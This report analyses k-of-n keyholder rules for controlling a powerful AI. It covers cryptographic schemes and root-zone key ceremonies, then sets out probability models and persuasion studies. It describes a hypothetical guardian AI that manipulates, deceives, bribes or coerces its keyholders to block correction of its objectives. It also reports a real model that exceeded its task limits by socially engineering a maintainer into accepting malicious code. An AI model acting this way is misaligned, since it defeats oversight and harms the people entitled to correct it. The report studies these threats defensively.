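# Manipulation, bribery and coercion of human keyholders by a superhuman AI

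## Keyholders, thresholds and the AI they govern

k-of-n authorization is a rule under which a decision takes effect only if at least k of n designated people approve it. A bank, for example, may require three of five executives to sign a large transfer. Some proposals for governing a very powerful AI would put its objectives under the same kind of rule, so that nobody, the developer included, could change what the system is for unless enough keyholders agreed. A keyholder is a person whose approval counts towards such a change. The number k is the threshold, and any k keyholders together make a quorum.

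Suppose nine people hold keys to a guardian AI, a system that watches other AI systems and stops those it judges dangerous. Five of the nine must agree before anyone can change its objectives. After the guardian shuts down a harmless system, some of the keyholders want to narrow its powers, but the guardian prefers to keep them. It argues better than any of the nine and has worked with all of them for years. The five-of-nine rule works well when a key is stolen, or when a keyholder dies or becomes dishonest. It is less clear how well the rule protects against the guardian itself, which does not need to bypass the rule if it can win over the keyholders.

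There are reasons to expect such a preference. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) argue that AI agents are likely to develop self-preservation and power-seeking as intermediate goals, whatever final goal people give them. A change of objectives threatens an agent's present goals much as a shutdown does. The paper also proposes a guardrail AI that would check the actions of other systems. Unlike the guardian in the example, which is an agent with a preference about the vote, this guardrail would have no goals of its own. If the design worked as intended, it would avoid most of the difficulty with the nine keyholders.

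### Three technical forms

The oldest way to build the rule is secret sharing. *How to Share a Secret* (Shamir, 1979) starts from a puzzle in which eleven scientists want a cabinet that opens only when six or more of them are present. With ordinary padlocks, this would take at least 462 locks and 252 keys per scientist, because every group of five needs a lock that none of its members can open.

Shamir's scheme uses polynomials instead of padlocks. Two points determine a straight line, three determine a parabola, and k points determine a polynomial of degree k − 1. Whoever sets up the scheme chooses a polynomial q(x) of degree k − 1 with the secret as its constant term and the other coefficients picked at random, then gives keyholder number i the value q(i). For example, if k = 2, the secret is 7 and the line is q(x) = 7 + 3x, the first three keyholders receive 10, 13 and 16. Any two of them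 can work out the line and find the secret at x = 0. One keyholder alone has a single point, and a line through that point can cross the vertical axis at any height. Shamir does the arithmetic modulo a prime number, so every candidate secret is equally likely to someone who holds only k − 1 shares. If five of nine keyholders are required, the polynomial has degree 4, and four keyholders who pool their shares learn nothing about the secret.

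Five of nine also fits the proportion n = 2k − 1, which Shamir called robust. The secret survives the destruction of four shares, and an opponent who obtains four of the remaining five still cannot rebuild it. An organization can also issue new shares of the same secret from time to time, so that shares leaked before and after a reissue cannot be combined. This helps against theft but not against a keyholder whom the AI has won over, because that keyholder receives a new share too.

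A secret protected by secret sharing is vulnerable while the keyholders use it. In Shamir's example of a company that signs its cheques digitally, a machine takes shares from any three executives and makes a temporary copy of the signing key, so the whole key is in one place until the machine destroys the copy. NIST (2019), the US standards institute, therefore described secret sharing as protection for stored data and pointed to other methods for secrets that people must use.

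A simpler form gives each keyholder a separate signing key and uses a program to count signatures. The Safe Foundation documents one such program, a contract on a blockchain that holds assets for several owners. The contract checks that each signer is a current owner, validates each signature and compares the number of valid approvals with a stored threshold. The owners can change that threshold by approving a transaction like any other. Under a 5-of-9 rule, the AI would therefore need to capture five keyholders only once, because they could lower the threshold to one and any one of them could then approve later transactions alone. Counted signatures are also public, and *Evolving Bitcoin Custody* (2023) notes that they reveal at least part of who is entitled to sign.

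Threshold signatures avoid both the reassembled key and the visible list. Each keyholder computes with a share of the key, and the results combine into one signature without anyone ever holding the whole key. Boneh and Komlo's *Threshold Signatures with Private Accountability* distinguishes private schemes, in which the signature hides both the threshold and the signers, from accountable ones, which identify everyone who signed. Private schemes keep an attacker from learning how many parties to compromise, but they also prevent anyone from tracing a fraudulent approval to the people who gave it. The paper's scheme hides the signers from the public but lets the holder of a tracing key identify them. This secrecy would be less useful to the nine keyholders than to a company with outside enemies, because the guardian probably already knows who they are.

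Standards for the third form are at an early stage. *NIST First Call for Multi-Party Threshold Schemes* (Brandão and Peralta, 2026) invited cryptographers to submit designs as reference material for future recommendations, and NIST was still hearing preview talks, 24 in total, in September and October 2026. Such schemes are secure only while the number of corrupted parties stays within a stated limit. The mathematics does not cover how hard it is to corrupt a party, which is most of the problem when the parties are people and the adversary is a superhuman AI.

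### The key ceremonies of the internet's root zone

IANA, which administers the root of the domain name system, has used a k-of-n rule with human keyholders since 2010. The domain name system translates names into network addresses, and its DNSSEC extensions let computers verify the answers through a chain of digital signatures. The chain starts from one key, the root key signing key. IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Key Management Policy* (2025) requires three of seven Crypto Officers to take part in activating the device that holds this key. Another key, which protects the backups, is split into seven shares, and five of them can restore it. No officer or holder of a key share may have ties to the three organizations that manage the root zone.

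Two sites, on the east and west coasts of the United States, each have their own seven officers. Another seven people hold recovery shares, making 21 active keyholders. IANA's *Trusted Community Representatives* lists them across 17 countries, with twelve more people in reserve. They are unpaid volunteers. IANA's *Criteria for Trusted Community Representatives* provides for background checks and makes officers eligible for compulsory retirement after five years, though one has served since 2010.

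An officer keeps a physical key to a safe-deposit box at the site. The box contains a smart card, and staff need cards from three officers to switch on the signing device, which never connects to a network. *Signing the root in public* (2025), a keyholder's account published by APNIC, the Asia-Pacific internet registry, describes how staff follow a written script, the officers check seals and serial numbers, and a livestream shows everything to the public. An officer at the 57th ceremony in April 2025 reported for LACNIC, the Latin American registry, that four officers attended, one more than required. The delicate switch to a new root key on 11 October 2026 also went as planned, according to *ICANNが新KSKへの切り替え完了と、今後の予定を発表* (2026), a notice from JPRS, the Japanese registry, though reports of some affected systems were still under assessment.

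This record is good evidence that people scattered over the world can keep a quorum going for sixteen years, but weaker evidence that they can resist capture. Root-zone officers unlock a box and confirm that staff followed the script, so an honest officer seldom has anything to decide. Keyholders of an AI would have to judge whether a change is wise, and an adversary has far more ways to influence that judgement than the use of a metal key. Unlike the root key, the AI may also have a stake in what its keyholders decide.

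The policy also requires emergency procedures for when too few keyholders can attend, and IANA's *Trusted Community Representative Roles* gives 48 to 72 hours as the expected notice for an emergency ceremony. Such procedures are hard to avoid because keyholders can fall ill or lose their visas. But when keyholders control an AI's objectives, a procedure that bypasses the quorum is a second authorization rule, and its threshold may be lower than the official one.

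### Forcing a change and blocking one

The AI captures a keyholder when it gets them, by any means, to approve or refuse as it wishes. It must capture k of the n keyholders to force a change through, but to prevent a correction it needs only enough refusals to leave fewer than k others. If b keyholders refuse, n − b remain, and the change fails when n − b is less than k. The smallest such b is n − k + 1. Any group of that size is a blocking set, and no change can pass while all its members refuse. Shamir noted in 1979 that a suitable choice of k and n gives a large enough minority "the power to block".

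| Rule | Keyholders needed to force a change | Keyholders needed to block every change |
|---|---|---|
| 5-of-9 | 5 | 5 |
| 6-of-9 | 6 | 4 |
| 7-of-9 | 7 | 3 |
| 8-of-9 | 8 | 2 |
| 9-of-9 | 9 | 1 |

The number of keyholders the AI must capture to force a change and the number it must capture to block one always add up to n + 1, so with nine keyholders, every step that makes forcing harder makes blocking easier by the same amount. A designer who fears that the AI will talk people into something reckless might move from 5-of-9 to 8-of-9. The AI would then need to capture eight keyholders to rewrite its objectives but only two to block a change to them, and any of the 36 possible pairs would do. If those objectives turn out to be wrong, the stricter rule makes it easier for the AI to stop people from correcting them.

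Adding keyholders can ease the trade-off, but only if the threshold rises too. Going from 5-of-9 to 5-of-13 raises the blocking set from five keyholders to nine, but forcing still takes only five, and the AI has four more people to choose from. Going to 7-of-13 instead raises both numbers from five to seven. These counts don't measure how likely any one keyholder is to give way.

They also assume that every keyholder would otherwise vote against the AI's wishes, but real keyholders disagree. If three of the nine honestly think the guardian should keep its powers, the AI needs two more refusals under 5-of-9 and none under 8-of-9.

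Blocking a change is also easier because the old objectives stay in force without a quorum. A keyholder who hesitates, asks for another month or misses the meeting therefore has the same effect as one who refuses. In the root zone, by contrast, signatures expire, so if officers stopped attending, the root would eventually have no valid ones. Similarly, an AI whose mandate lapsed unless k keyholders renewed it would need k approvals to stay as it is.

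### Five channels of influence

The AI might capture a keyholder through five channels, illustrated here with one who leans towards approving an amendment to narrow the guardian's powers. In persuasion, the AI uses arguments and appeals to convince her that refusing is right, without making false statements or changing what she stands to gain or lose. In deception, it gives her a false belief that bears on the vote, for instance that the amendment would also disable an emergency stop. In impersonation, it might phone her in a trusted colleague's voice, or write to the organizers in her name to withdraw her approval. In bribery, it offers her a benefit for her vote, such as money for her laboratory. In coercion, it threatens to harm her if she votes for the amendment, for example by releasing her medical records.

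The same words can belong to different channels. Suppose the AI tells her, "If this passes, someone will attack the hospital network within a month." This is persuasion if the warning is true and the AI has no part in the attack, deception if the AI knows the warning is false, and coercion if the AI means to arrange the attack itself. A payment that depends on her vote is a bribe, but an argument that the guardian's present powers keep hospitals safe, including hers, is persuasion, because she would share in that benefit however she voted.

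Bribery and coercion are hard to separate when the AI already provides something. Suppose it has been paying for the care of a keyholder's father and says it will stop unless she signs. This is coercion if she was entitled to expect the payments to continue, and bribery if they were due to end and the AI is offering to extend them. Impersonation is strictly a form of deception about who is speaking, but it deserves separate treatment because it can bypass the keyholder entirely and because cryptography offers some defence against it. The AI cannot produce her signature without her signing key. Signatures offer little defence against the other channels, because the right person signs with the right key and the program that counts approvals cannot detect that she was misled or afraid.

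### How the governed system differs from an outside attacker

An outside attacker has to reach the keyholders first, and an unexpected approach from a stranger is a warning sign. The guardian AI may already work with all nine every day and advise them on what an amendment would do. It may also supply the facts, since the logs of the mistaken shutdown come from its own systems, and in the worst case the keyholders have no other source. If it also runs the software that carries, translates or summarizes their messages to one another, it can see who is wavering and has some influence over what each hears from the rest.

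Bengio and colleagues also note that an AI can run many instances in parallel and exchange information among them at high speed. It could easily hold nine conversations at once, each fitted to one keyholder and informed by the other eight, which would strain a human lobbyist. The keyholders could refuse all contact with it, but they would then decide about a very complex system without advice from the party that knows most about it, and that advice may be sound. A keyholder who changes her mind after a good argument from the AI has done what a conscientious keyholder should, but from the outside her vote looks the same as that of a keyholder who was manipulated, bribed or coerced.

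An AI has reason to capture keyholders only if it cannot act without their keys. This report assumes that it can't. The AI cannot rewrite its own objectives, break the cryptography, tamper with the program that counts approvals, or carry on under the old objectives after a valid vote to change them. Its remaining way to get the outcome it prefers is to obtain keyholders' approvals or keys, either from them or from the people around them. This is a demanding assumption. In the root zone, a tamper-resistant device in a guarded room enforces the rule, and the device can destroy the key if somebody interferes with it. An equivalent for an AI would have to protect the model itself and every system able to modify it, against an adversary that may be better at computer security than the people who built the protection. If that protection fails, the AI can act without the keys, however many people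 hold them.

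## How the number of keyholders changes the odds

The sizes of a quorum and a blocking set show how many keyholders the AI must capture, but not how likely it is to succeed. For a simple first estimate, suppose the AI tries to capture each of the n keyholders before a vote, and each attempt succeeds with the same probability p. Suppose also that the attempts are independent, so capturing one keyholder doesn't change the chance of capturing another. The rule fails if the AI captures at least k of the n.

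The AI captures one particular group of j keyholders, and nobody else, with probability p^j × (1 − p)^(n − j). There are C(n, j) different groups of j people among n, so the chance of exactly j captures is C(n, j) times as large. Adding this up for every j that is large enough gives the binomial formula:

P(at least k captures) = Σ C(n, j) × p^j × (1 − p)^(n − j), summed from j = k to j = n

For a 3-of-5 rule and p = 0.1, the ten possible groups of three contribute 10 × 0.001 × 0.81 = 0.0081. Groups of four add 0.00045 and the full five add 0.00001, for a total of about 0.0086. The table gives the same calculation for other rules. Its values of p are illustrations, not estimates of what any AI can do.

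| Rule | p = 0.1 | p = 0.3 | p = 0.6 | p = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3-of-5 | 0.0086 | 0.16 | 0.68 | 0.99 |
| 5-of-9 | 0.0009 | 0.10 | 0.73 | 0.999 |
| 3-of-9 | 0.053 | 0.54 | 0.97 | over 0.999 |
| 7-of-9 | 0.000003 | 0.004 | 0.23 | 0.95 |

### Adding people or raising the threshold

At p = 0.1, going from a 3-of-5 rule to 5-of-9 makes failure about ten times less likely. Adding the same four keyholders but keeping the threshold at three makes failure about six times more likely than under 3-of-5. A 5-of-13 rule fails with probability 0.0065, roughly seven times the probability for 5-of-9, while 7-of-13 fails with probability 0.0001.

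Two specialists in nuclear security had a similar argument about guards. In *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004), the political scientist Scott Sagan questioned the rush to add guards at American nuclear facilities after September 2001, partly because any new guard might be working with the terrorists. Bunn and Sagan report in *A Worst Practices Guide to Insider Threats* that insiders committed or assisted every theft of nuclear material whose circumstances are known. If one traitor is enough to cause a disaster and each guard has a 10% chance of being one, the risk is 41% with five guards and 61% with nine. In *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job* (2004), Bunn accepted the point but replied that a larger force also has enough people for a two-person rule on critical tasks. Russia's nuclear weapons guards work under a three-person rule. Sagan's objection applies to adding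 people without raising the number who must collude to cause a disaster, and Bunn's reply depends on raising that number.

Bunn also warned that hurried recruitment can weaken background checks, so p may rise with n. If five carefully chosen keyholders each have p = 0.1, a 5-of-9 rule is safer than 3-of-5 only while the average p in the larger group stays below about 0.165. The larger group can tolerate a greater proportional rise in p when p is very small. In *On Cryptocurrency Wallet Design*, Eyal (2021) modelled digital wallets protected by several keys, with a 1% chance that a thief takes any given key. A wallet with seven keys was about ten times less likely to fail than one with three, even when the owner was three times as likely to lose each of the seven. One per cent may be a fair guess for a key in a safe, but it would be optimistic for a person whom a superhuman AI is trying to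 win over.

### When a larger group is weaker

At p = 0.6, larger groups do worse. The AI defeats 3-of-5 with probability 0.68, 5-of-9 with probability 0.73, and a bare majority of 101 keyholders with probability 0.98. On average it captures 60% of the keyholders, and it needs only a bare majority. The rule therefore holds only when the AI captures a smaller share than average, and a large enough shortfall is less likely in a larger group.

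Condorcet's jury theorem, published in 1785, uses the same arithmetic. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* lists its assumptions as a choice between two options, a majority vote, and competent, independent voters. If each voter has a probability above one half of picking the better option, a majority is more likely to be right than a single voter, and its probability of being right approaches certainty as the group grows. If each voter's probability is below one half, the majority is more likely to be wrong than a single voter, and its probability of being wrong approaches certainty as the group grows.

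The theorem is a good reason to have several keyholders. If nine people each judge a proposed change correctly with probability 0.7, their majority decision will be right 90% of the time. But if the AI's influence lowers each person's probability to 0.4, the majority will be right only 27% of the time, and asking only one of them would be better.

For rules that require more than a majority, the turning point moves to the required share. Fey (2001), in *A Note on the Condorcet Jury Theorem with Supermajority Voting Rules*, proved that a large enough group almost always reaches the required share if p is above it and almost never does if p is below it. A large body of keyholders with a two-thirds rule is therefore safe against forced changes while p stays below two thirds. When p is close to the turning point, the group has to be very large for the theorem to be of much use. In Fey's example,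 100 voters with p = 0.673 reach a required two-thirds share with a probability of only 0.5752.

Fey also showed that for large groups the average p determines the outcome, even if some voters are far more reliable than others. In a group of nine, the differences between keyholders also matter. Suppose the AI must capture five of the nine, and has a 0.3 chance with each of three keyholders and none with the other six. The average is 0.1, but the AI can never capture five. If instead it is certain to capture five keyholders and has a 0.1 chance with each of the rest, the average is 0.6 and the 5-of-9 rule is certain to fail, although the binomial formula gives a 0.73 chance of failure. Unequal keyholders therefore help the defence when the AI is weak and help the AI when it is strong.

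### When one report ends the attempt

So far we have assumed that a failed approach has no consequences for the AI. In practice, a keyholder who recognizes an attempted bribe may tell the others, who may suspend the vote or cut off the AI's access to the keyholders. Suppose the AI approaches keyholders one at a time. Each approach succeeds with probability p, leads to a report with probability r, and otherwise ends in a refusal without a report, after which the AI moves on to the next keyholder. A single report ends the whole attempt.

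A quiet refusal only reduces the number of people left to try. Leaving quiet refusals aside, the next outcome is a capture with probability p/(p + r) and a report with probability r/(p + r). The AI needs k captures before any report, so its chance of success is at most (p/(p + r))^k. This is an upper bound because the AI may run out of keyholders first.

If p = 0.5 and r = 0.25, again only as illustrations, the ceiling is 0.30 when the AI needs three captures and 0.13 when it needs five. With exactly five and nine keyholders, the chances are slightly lower, at 0.27 and 0.125 respectively. Without reporting, both rules would fail half the time. Even the reversal at p = 0.6 disappears if r is only 0.1. The AI then defeats 3-of-5 with probability 0.53 and 5-of-9 with 0.42.

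This is the strongest case for more keyholders, because it holds even if they are easy to capture. As long as r is above zero, each additional capture the AI needs multiplies the ceiling by a number smaller than one. But the benefit comes from raising the threshold, since the total number of keyholders, n, does not appear in the formula. A 5-of-13 rule has the same ceiling as a 5-of-9 rule, and the four extra people only give the AI more chances to reach it.

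The benefit of adding keyholders can also be small. With p = 0.9 and r = 0.05, the ceiling is 0.85 for three captures and 0.76 for five. To bring it below 1%, a designer would need a threshold of 86, which under majority rule means 171 keyholders. With p = 0.5 and r = 0.25, a threshold of 12 would be enough, which means 23 keyholders. Making reporting more likely may therefore be more useful than recruiting more people.

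### Whether people notice, report and are believed

The argument assumes that a keyholder notices the approach, reports it, and finds somebody who believes the report. Research on phishing, in which attackers send deceptive emails to get passwords or access, gives some evidence on noticing. *Phishing in Organizations* (Lain, Kostiainen and Čapkun, 2021) describes a 15-month experiment in which more than 14,000 employees of one company received simulated phishing emails and could report them with a button. Employees who used computers often for varied work reported 22% of the simulated emails, compared with 7.6% for those who used computers mainly for one specialized program.

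If nine keyholders each received one such email and decided independently, the chance of at least one report would be 89% at the higher rate and 51% at the lower one. Reports also came quickly, about a tenth within five minutes and 30% to 40% within half an hour. Speed matters because a report is useful only if it arrives before the change takes effect, and an AI could approach all nine keyholders at once.

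These figures probably overstate how well keyholders would do. Employees know that phishing emails exist, but a keyholder who believes a misleading summary from her usual AI adviser sees nothing to report. Lain and colleagues found that when employees fell for a test email and no training page told them so afterwards, only 6% reported it immediately.

People who notice an attempt to corrupt them often keep quiet. EPOSM (2021), a European research project on match-fixing in sport, found that 48% of those who had encountered a proposal to fix a match had never told anyone. Those who spoke up mostly told teammates, coaches or club board members, and very few used an anonymous reporting line or went to the police. In a University of Limerick survey, 36% of players approached in the previous year said they would not report their suspicions, mainly because they didn't trust the process or its confidentiality.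 Match-fixing is closer to the keyholders' situation than phishing is, because the target usually understands what the other person wants. Keyholders might still report approaches more often than athletes do, because reporting would be part of their job.

Whoever receives a report also has to believe it. About 68% of the reports in the phishing experiment were accurate, so many were false alarms. The company used an automatic filter, which decided about nine in ten reports of emails from outside the experiment without human help. That is sensible for ordinary email, but if the governed AI ran a filter like this on its own keyholders' reports, it would be judging complaints about itself.

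Captured keyholders might also expose the scheme later, and a larger group has more people who could talk. *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs* (Grimes, 2016) models this effect using known scandals. A later version of the model, in *Medical disinformation and the unviable nature of COVID-19 conspiracy theories* (Grimes, 2021), puts the weekly rate of exposure at 1 − (1 − q)^N, where N is the number of conspirators and q is each one's chance of giving the secret away. With q at about 8 in 100 million, a conspiracy of some 53,000 public-health staff would have an even chance of exposure within 171 weeks.

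For five captured keyholders, the same rate gives a chance of about 2 in 100,000 that the secret leaks within a year. Grimes chose this rate to favour the conspirators, but even a rate a thousand times higher would give only a 2% chance. A secret among five people is fairly safe unless one of them decides to come forward, and those whom the AI deceived may not know they have a secret.

### The odds of blocking a change

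The binomial formula also gives the probability that the AI blocks a change if k is replaced by n − k + 1. Under 7-of-9 and p = 0.1, the AI forces a change with probability 0.000003 and blocks one with probability 0.053, which is the table's figure for 3-of-9. At p = 0.6, the probabilities are 0.23 and 0.97. Reporting does not remove the gap. With p = 0.5 and r = 0.25, the ceiling is 0.06 for the seven captures needed to force a change and 0.30 for the three needed to block one.

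Fey's result leads to the same conclusion for large bodies. Under a two-thirds rule, the AI can block almost any change once p exceeds one third and force almost any change once p exceeds two thirds. Between those values, a large body would rarely pass either a harmful change to the AI's objectives or a correction to them.

If forcing and blocking are equally bad, the best rule maximizes the smaller of two numbers, the captures needed to force and the captures needed to block. Eyal's wallets face a similar trade-off, since a wallet fails if a thief can use it or if its owner cannot. When theft was the only risk, an additional key improved security only if it made the total odd. With nine keyholders and a threshold of five, the AI needs five captures to force or to block. Adding a tenth keyholder leaves one of these numbers at five, whether the threshold stays at five or rises to six. At p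 = 0.1, the chance that the AI can force or block rises from 0.0009 to 0.0016. With an eleventh keyholder and a threshold of six, it falls to 0.0003.

These comparisons use the same p and r for both aims, which probably understates the danger of blocking. Hesitation has the same effect as refusal, so the AI can suggest waiting for more evidence. Keyholders are more likely to accept that suggestion than a request to approve something drastic, and less likely to report it. If any report suspends the vote, one captured keyholder can also block a change alone by making a false report. To prevent this, the keyholders could respond to a report by cutting off the AI's access to them and continuing with the vote.

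### Weak targets, repeated attempts and dependence

The reporting model treats every keyholder alike, but an AI that knows them well can start with those who are easiest to capture and least likely to report. Suppose five of nine keyholders have p = 0.8 and r = 0.05, while the other four have p = 0.2 and r = 0.45. With the average p and r, the formula gives at most a 0.17 chance of five captures. If the AI approaches only the five easy targets and can return to anyone who quietly refused, its chance is (0.8/0.85)^5, or 0.74. The other four don't lower this chance, because the AI never approaches them and so they have nothing to report.

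A low p also gives less protection when attempts are repeated. Ho, Mirian and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice*, followed more than 19,500 employees of a hospital system through eight months of simulated phishing. About 10% clicked on the link in a typical simulation, but more than 56% did so at least once. Eight independent attempts with a 10% chance each would give 57%, although the close match is partly luck, since click rates ranged from 1% or 2% for some emails to more than 30% for others.

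Other workforces resisted better. In the experiment by Lain and colleagues, 32% clicked at least once over eight emails, and *Sustaining Cyber Awareness* (2025) found that at least 35.5% of employees fell for an attempt within a year. Clicking a link is a much smaller step than approving a change to an AI's objectives, so these percentages do not transfer to keyholders, but small chances accumulate over repeated attempts in the same way. If p is 0.1 for one attempt and the AI can make eight, it captures each keyholder with probability 0.57. The chance that 5-of-9 fails then rises from 0.0009 to 0.67, and 3-of-5 becomes slightly safer, at 0.63.

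All these figures also depend on keyholders being compromised independently of one another. Eyal's model makes the same assumption, although he mentions that two employees could defect together. If a single argument had a 10% chance of persuading all nine keyholders and otherwise persuaded none, a 5-of-9 rule would fail with probability 0.1, the same as a rule with one keyholder.

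## Persuading a keyholder

Researchers have measured how far a conversation with an AI changes people's minds, which gives some evidence of how likely an AI is to capture a keyholder through persuasion. Their participants had no duty to resist and lost little or nothing by agreeing, so the results need some adjustment before they apply to the nine keyholders of the guardian AI.

### Fourteen minutes with a stranger

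*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments that tested AI against human persuaders, with 6,923 participants and 18,978 conversations. The researchers registered their plans for all four before collecting any data. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a position on British policy from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a persuader, and rated it again. A typical conversation lasted 14 minutes. Nobody told the participants whether they were talking to a person or an AI, and a control group chatted with an AI about a neutral topic.

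Prizes of up to £1,000 gave most of the human persuaders good reason to try hard. The tournament winners came from the top tenth of 1,154 online workers. The canvassers worked for a British fundraising firm and had typically held about 10,000 conversations in their careers. The debaters had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They chose the positions they expected to argue best and spent about eight paid hours on research. Forty-three of them returned for the second experiment after two four-hour sessions with a coaching tool. The tool let them chat with the AI and see what it would have written in their place.

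| Human persuaders | Number | Shift in opinion, compared with the control group (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Tournament winners | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 43 | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The AI moved opinions by about 13 points, more than the estimated effect of any individual human. Its lead over the coached debaters comes from the second experiment alone. Estimated the same way, its lead before coaching was 6.0 points, so coaching may have helped, though the debaters' own improvement was too small to distinguish from chance.

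The AI wrote 294 words per reply and answered in under a second, while the debaters wrote 54 words and took about a minute and a half. When the researchers held the AI to roughly human length and speed, it tied with the coached debaters and made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37. Across all the groups, human and AI, the number of claims predicted persuasiveness very well, and better than the number of accurate claims did. Participants could barely tell when a persuader was making things up. The AI's lead seems to come from how much information it can supply in a short time. Limiting the length and speed of its messages would have removed that lead but left it as persuasive as a coached champion debater.

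In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. The human persuaders were 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised money for that charity for seven years. The canvassers raised the average donation by 6.6 pence compared with the control group, and the AI raised it by 21.3 pence.

The effects had mostly faded when Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after the conversations about policy. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. They also detected no effect on a new donation.

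Unlike these participants, the keyholders would know that they were talking to an AI. In *From People to Prompts*, Tomaino (2026) found that this belief made people less guarded about everyday matters of opinion, such as whether to exercise in the morning or the evening. An AI wrote all the persuasive messages in his studies, but some participants believed that they came from another person. Those who believed they were talking to an AI argued back less and changed their minds more. Tomaino found that many people see little point in arguing with an AI because they regard its position as fixed.

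### When the AI argues for something false

An AI that argues this well would be less worrying if it could only persuade people of true conclusions. *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 3,996 Americans that tested whether AI has this limit. Each participant named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, and an AI then argued either for or against it. An automated fact-check rated 91% of the theories in the first three experiments as false.

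In the first experiment, a version of the language model GPT-4o without safeguards raised belief by 13.6 points when it argued for the theory and lowered belief by 12.1 points when it argued against. The ordinary version of GPT-4o had much the same effects. Participants' trust in AI rose after either kind of conversation, but more when the AI had argued for the theory. However, very large changes in belief were more often towards the truth. In the first experiment, 16% of participants moved by 40 points or more when the AI argued against the theory, compared with 7% when it argued for it.

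Among newer models, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4 raised belief by 16 to 23 points when told to argue for a theory. GPT-5.2 mostly argued against the theory despite the instruction, so belief fell by 14 points.

Much of this was deception rather than persuasion, because the researchers allowed the models to invent evidence. But in the third experiment, they told GPT-4o to use only accurate arguments. Its ability to promote the theories fell by about two thirds, to 4.6 points, while its ability to argue against them hardly changed. The remaining effect came largely from paltering, the use of true statements to create a false impression.

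Corrections also worked. After the first experiment, another copy of the model told the misled participants which claims were false. Their belief fell by 19.2 points and ended below where it had started. Neither remedy transfers easily to keyholders. An accuracy instruction helps only if the AI obeys it, and a correction needs somebody who knows that the keyholder has heard a one-sided case. These participants also heard the correction immediately, before they had acted on the belief.

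### Advice with a hidden aim

A keyholder is more likely to meet the guardian as an adviser than as an opponent in a debate. Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, asked 233 people to make hypothetical choices about purchases or emotional problems with the help of an AI assistant. One version of the assistant tried to help. Another secretly tried to steer people towards a harmful option, and a third had the same hidden aim and established psychological tactics to draw on.

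With either manipulative assistant, people switched to a harmful option in about 60% of purchase decisions and 42% of emotional ones. With the helpful assistant, they switched in 28% or 36% of purchase decisions (the paper gives both figures) and 13% of emotional ones. The psychological tactics added little to the effect, and the assistant that used them relied more on pleasant ones, such as charm, than on pressure. Guilt and false urgency each appeared in at most about 5% of its responses.

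Between 76% and 87% of the people with a manipulative assistant found it helpful. But some mentioned signs of a hidden motive without being asked: 13% of those with the plain manipulative assistant and 29% of those with the tactical one in the purchase scenarios, and 8% and 10% in the emotional scenarios. If nine keyholders each noticed independently at these rates, the chance that at least one would notice would be between 53% and 95%. That is encouraging for a rule that depends on reports, provided the keyholder who notices speaks up and the guardian is no subtler than a language model from 2025.

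In these experiments, the researchers told the AI to persuade or manipulate. *What have we learnt about how AI systems can influence people?* (2026), the UK AI Security Institute's review of two years of its own research with over 80,000 participants, describes a model that turned to influence without permission. In the summer of 2026, while trying to solve a cybersecurity challenge, the model went beyond the task's limits and used social engineering on the maintainer of an open-source project, aiming to persuade them to accept malicious code. A maintainer decides what goes into a program, so this one was in effect a keyholder under a 1-of-1 rule.

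### Whether this is superhuman persuasion

Superhuman persuasion means being clearly more persuasive than the best human persuaders on several dimensions. Short text conversations with strangers are only one of these dimensions. The AI also only tied with a champion at human speed, which suggests that its advantage came from making more arguments rather than better ones.

Linch, who writes for the research organization Forethought, places current AI persuasion within the human range. Linch's *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings but (probably) not in the world* (2026) rates it, broadly construed, between the median person and the median professional. *Why I worry about superhuman AI persuasion* (2026) rates laboratory performance higher, between professionals and the best humans. Linch gives the lower rating outside the laboratory partly because people whose work depends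 on persuasion have adopted language models no faster than other office workers, whereas software engineers adopted them very quickly. Linch also objects that the donation experiment involved only fractions of a pound.

Laboratory studies may also understate what AI can do, since researchers have to treat participants decently. Linch describes a covert experiment in which researchers in Zurich used GPT-4o to write for accounts on a Reddit forum where users invite others to change their views. The accounts did better than about 98% of real users. In OpenAI's test, where paid raters judged the model's written arguments, GPT-4o had reached only about the 78th percentile. The Zurich accounts lied about who they were, and one posed as a trauma counsellor. A guardian that wanted to capture its keyholders might be just as willing to deceive them.

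*Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026) draws a more sceptical conclusion from the same laboratory results. Every political campaign and intelligence agency can use these models, so if the models were as powerful as the experiments suggest, their effects should be visible, and Tadepalli finds no evidence of them. Tadepalli argues that an AI can win a debate but "can't make you listen". Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, also considers attention harder to get than agreement. He cites an estimate that, including the cost of reaching people, AI persuasion costs $48 to $75 per persuaded voter, compared with $100 for traditional campaigning, which is a useful but not revolutionary saving.

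Lack of attention explains fairly well why AI persuasion has had little visible effect on elections, but it would do little to protect keyholders. They have to consider each proposal, and if the guardian is their main source of technical advice, they are already paying attention to it. They would be safer if the real-world effects are missing because people who change their opinions rarely change what they do. The donation experiment is evidence against that explanation, at least for actions that cost less than a pound.

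Forecasts differ too. Linch thinks AI is reasonably likely to exceed the best humans at persuasion in the near future, but by December 2026 had become somewhat less confident that this would happen before AI research is fully automated. The forum essay *Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do* gives a reason why AI may take longer to surpass humans at persuasion than at mathematics. Persuading others has long affected how many children people have, so evolution has probably optimized the human mind far more for persuasion.

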